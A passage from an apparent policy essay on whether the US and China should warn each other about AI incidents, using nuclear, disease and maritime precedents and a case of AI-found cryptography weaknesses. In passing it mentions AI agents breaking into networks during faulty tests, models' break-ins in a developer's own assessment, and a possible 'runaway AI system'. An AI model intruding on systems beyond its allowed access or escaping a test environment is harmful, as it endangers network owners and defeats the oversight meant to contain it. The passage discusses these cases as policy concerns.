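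Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, thinks that people in technology neglect this kind of danger in favour of imaginary ones. The title overstates how close the two countries came to war, since a person caught the error and boarding one ship might not have led to war. But he is right that a mistake by a military analyst's chatbot could be more dangerous between these countries than a break-in at a software company.

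Read literally, the rule required a notice because the error nearly caused serious harm to a Chinese ship, but it is very hard to imagine Washington sending one. Beijing also had nothing left to do once the troops had stood down. An urgent message would have been useful only while the aircraft were in the air and a Chinese crew or satellite might have seen them, and it should then have gone over a military line. ABC News reports that the September summit also produced an agreement to speed up work on military crisis communications.

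Huxiu points out that CNN published its story on 18 September, two days before Bessent proposed the channel, and suggests that the story led to the proposal. The timing is weak evidence for this, since American researchers had been proposing such a channel since 2024.

### Reasons to stay silent, and reasons to speak

A government that reports an incident may reveal how capable an unreleased model is, which safeguards failed, or which of its networks were easy to enter. Karson and Koh would limit incident notices to technical facts and leave out questions of blame and intelligence. That would help, but a skilled reader could still learn something just from the fact that a model had broken into a well-defended system.

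Companies and officials also fear blame. A developer may face lawsuits from victims of an incident, and an American official who warned Beijing about an American company's mistake would probably have to explain the warning to Congress. Countries can suffer for reporting disease outbreaks. In November 2021 South African scientists identified the COVID-19 variant later named Omicron, and their government reported it promptly. Within days dozens of countries had stopped flights from southern Africa, although the health regulations tell states to avoid unnecessary restrictions, and South Africa lost a tourist season.

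Governments could also misuse the notices. Beijing could quote an American warning as proof that American models are dangerous, and Washington could do the same with a Chinese one. Bessent already argues publicly that "dangerous" Chinese models are being used in cyberattacks. A government could send a false notice to disguise an attack as an accident, or report a minor incident to see how the other side reacts. A rule that no notice counts as an admission of fault would address the legal risk of sending one, but it wouldn't stop the other side from using the notice as propaganda.

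The best reason to warn a rival, as with the Liberty, is that it might otherwise mistake an accident for an attack. Suppose an American company's AI agents entered a Chinese power company's network during a faulty test. Chinese engineers would see an intrusion from the United States that looked like the work of a state. If Washington said nothing, Beijing might well retaliate. Al-Sayed adds that civilian and military networks are entangled, and that American nuclear policy in 2022 did not rule out a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks of strategic importance. A prompt message admitting the accident and offering the information needed to stop it might not convince anyone, but it would give cautious officials in Beijing an argument for waiting.

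Silence also protects a government only while the incident stays secret. Swedish radiation alarms exposed the Soviet Union's Chernobyl accident within two days, and victims of AI break-ins keep their own records. If the other side is likely to discover an incident anyway, a government loses little by reporting it and gains some credit for honesty. Governments are much more tempted to hide incidents that leave no trace abroad, such as the theft of a model's weights by criminals. But the other country would badly need a warning about such a theft, because the criminals could use the model against anyone.

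Much therefore depends on whether each side expects to need the other's warnings. Karson and Koh think the two governments' views of the risks are converging. They note that China's national emergency plan now lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. If both governments mainly feared criminals and accidents, they would have similar reasons to keep the channel open, and neither could easily demand concessions for taking part.

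### Weaknesses in cryptography, a hard case

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The agency wanted any further work to go through a small team that coordinated with it. The companies' AI models had found weaknesses, which the companies had reported to the US government. The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement on 5 December. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

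This seems to call for a notice under the trial rule. Banks and companies in both countries use much of the same cryptography, although China has its own algorithms for many official purposes, and a serious weakness could do great harm. Yet no American government would tell Beijing at this stage. The NSA protects American communications and also reads foreign ones, so a weakness is both a danger and an opportunity for it. Even a notice without details could do damage, because mathematicians who know that a particular system has a flaw will search harder for it, and Chinese companies have AI models that could help them.

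China would probably do the same. Since 2021 it has required companies to report newly found security flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and Western security specialists suspect that Chinese intelligence services see the reports.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that a discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, secrecy may not protect anyone for long. There is a partial precedent from 2008, when software makers secretly prepared fixes for a serious flaw in the internet's address system and released them on the same day. Everyone received the warning and the fixes together, and no government had to confide in a rival.

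A weakness that nobody has exploited is better left out of the incident channel until a repair exists. If criminals or a runaway AI system began to use it, it would become an incident, and each government would have good reason to tell the other what to switch off. But Washington and Beijing should state this exclusion in advance. Otherwise, if one side later learned that the other had known about a weakness, it would see the silence as a broken promise.

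### Urgent warnings and later lessons

This section has so far used "warning" for two tasks that need different people: telling the other side what is happening in time for it to act, and discussing later why it happened and how to prevent it next time. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes notification procedures separately from routine information sharing and reviews after incidents.

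Urgent warnings need an office staffed day and night, with a standard form in both languages and permission to send it without a week of consultation. Attachés and independent scientists are poorly suited to this job. An attaché may be asleep or travelling and can speak only on instructions, and a scientist who calls a foreign colleague without permission may be breaking the law. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang just for warning other doctors. The duty officers still need a specialist with them to tell serious incidents from trivial ones. Chatham House credits direct contact between technical experts with helping countries respond to the WannaCry malware, which spread around the world in 2017, because the experts could work outside the constraints of normal diplomacy.

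Scientists are much better suited to reviewing an incident afterward than to issuing an urgent warning. In August 1986, four months after Chernobyl, the Soviet chemist Valery Legasov spent about five hours explaining the accident to foreign specialists in Vienna. His frankness surprised many of them, though he put most of the blame on the operators and said too little about flaws in the reactor's design. In 1992, with more evidence, international experts gave those flaws more weight. Unlike an urgent warning, a review can still succeed when the first account is incomplete.

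The companies that run reactors went further in 1989, when they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members inspect one another's plants and share reports of accidents and near misses in confidence. Soviet and Western operators both joined from the start, and Chinese operators belong today. A similar body for AI developers would answer Al-Sayed's objection that companies hold the information. But it would be harder to arrange, because AI developers in different countries constantly compete for customers, while reactor operators rarely do.

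Godek and Elmgren take their model from the regular talks between American and Chinese officers on safety at sea and in the air. These have run since 1998 and show that the two countries can keep up a narrow, practical dialogue. But China cancelled meetings in August 2022 after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. A forum for sharing lessons can survive such a gap, but an emergency line that closed for twenty months would leave anyone who relied on it worse off than if it had never existed.

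Attachés could help exchange lessons by following up unclear notices and arranging for specialists to meet a few months after an incident. Linda Quick's job in Beijing went further, but neither government would now admit a rival's official to an AI laboratory on those terms. The specialists could begin with incidents that are already public. Any Chinese developer can read Anthropic's assessment of its own models' break-ins, and neither side would have to reveal a model or a secret task to discuss how to seal a test environment.
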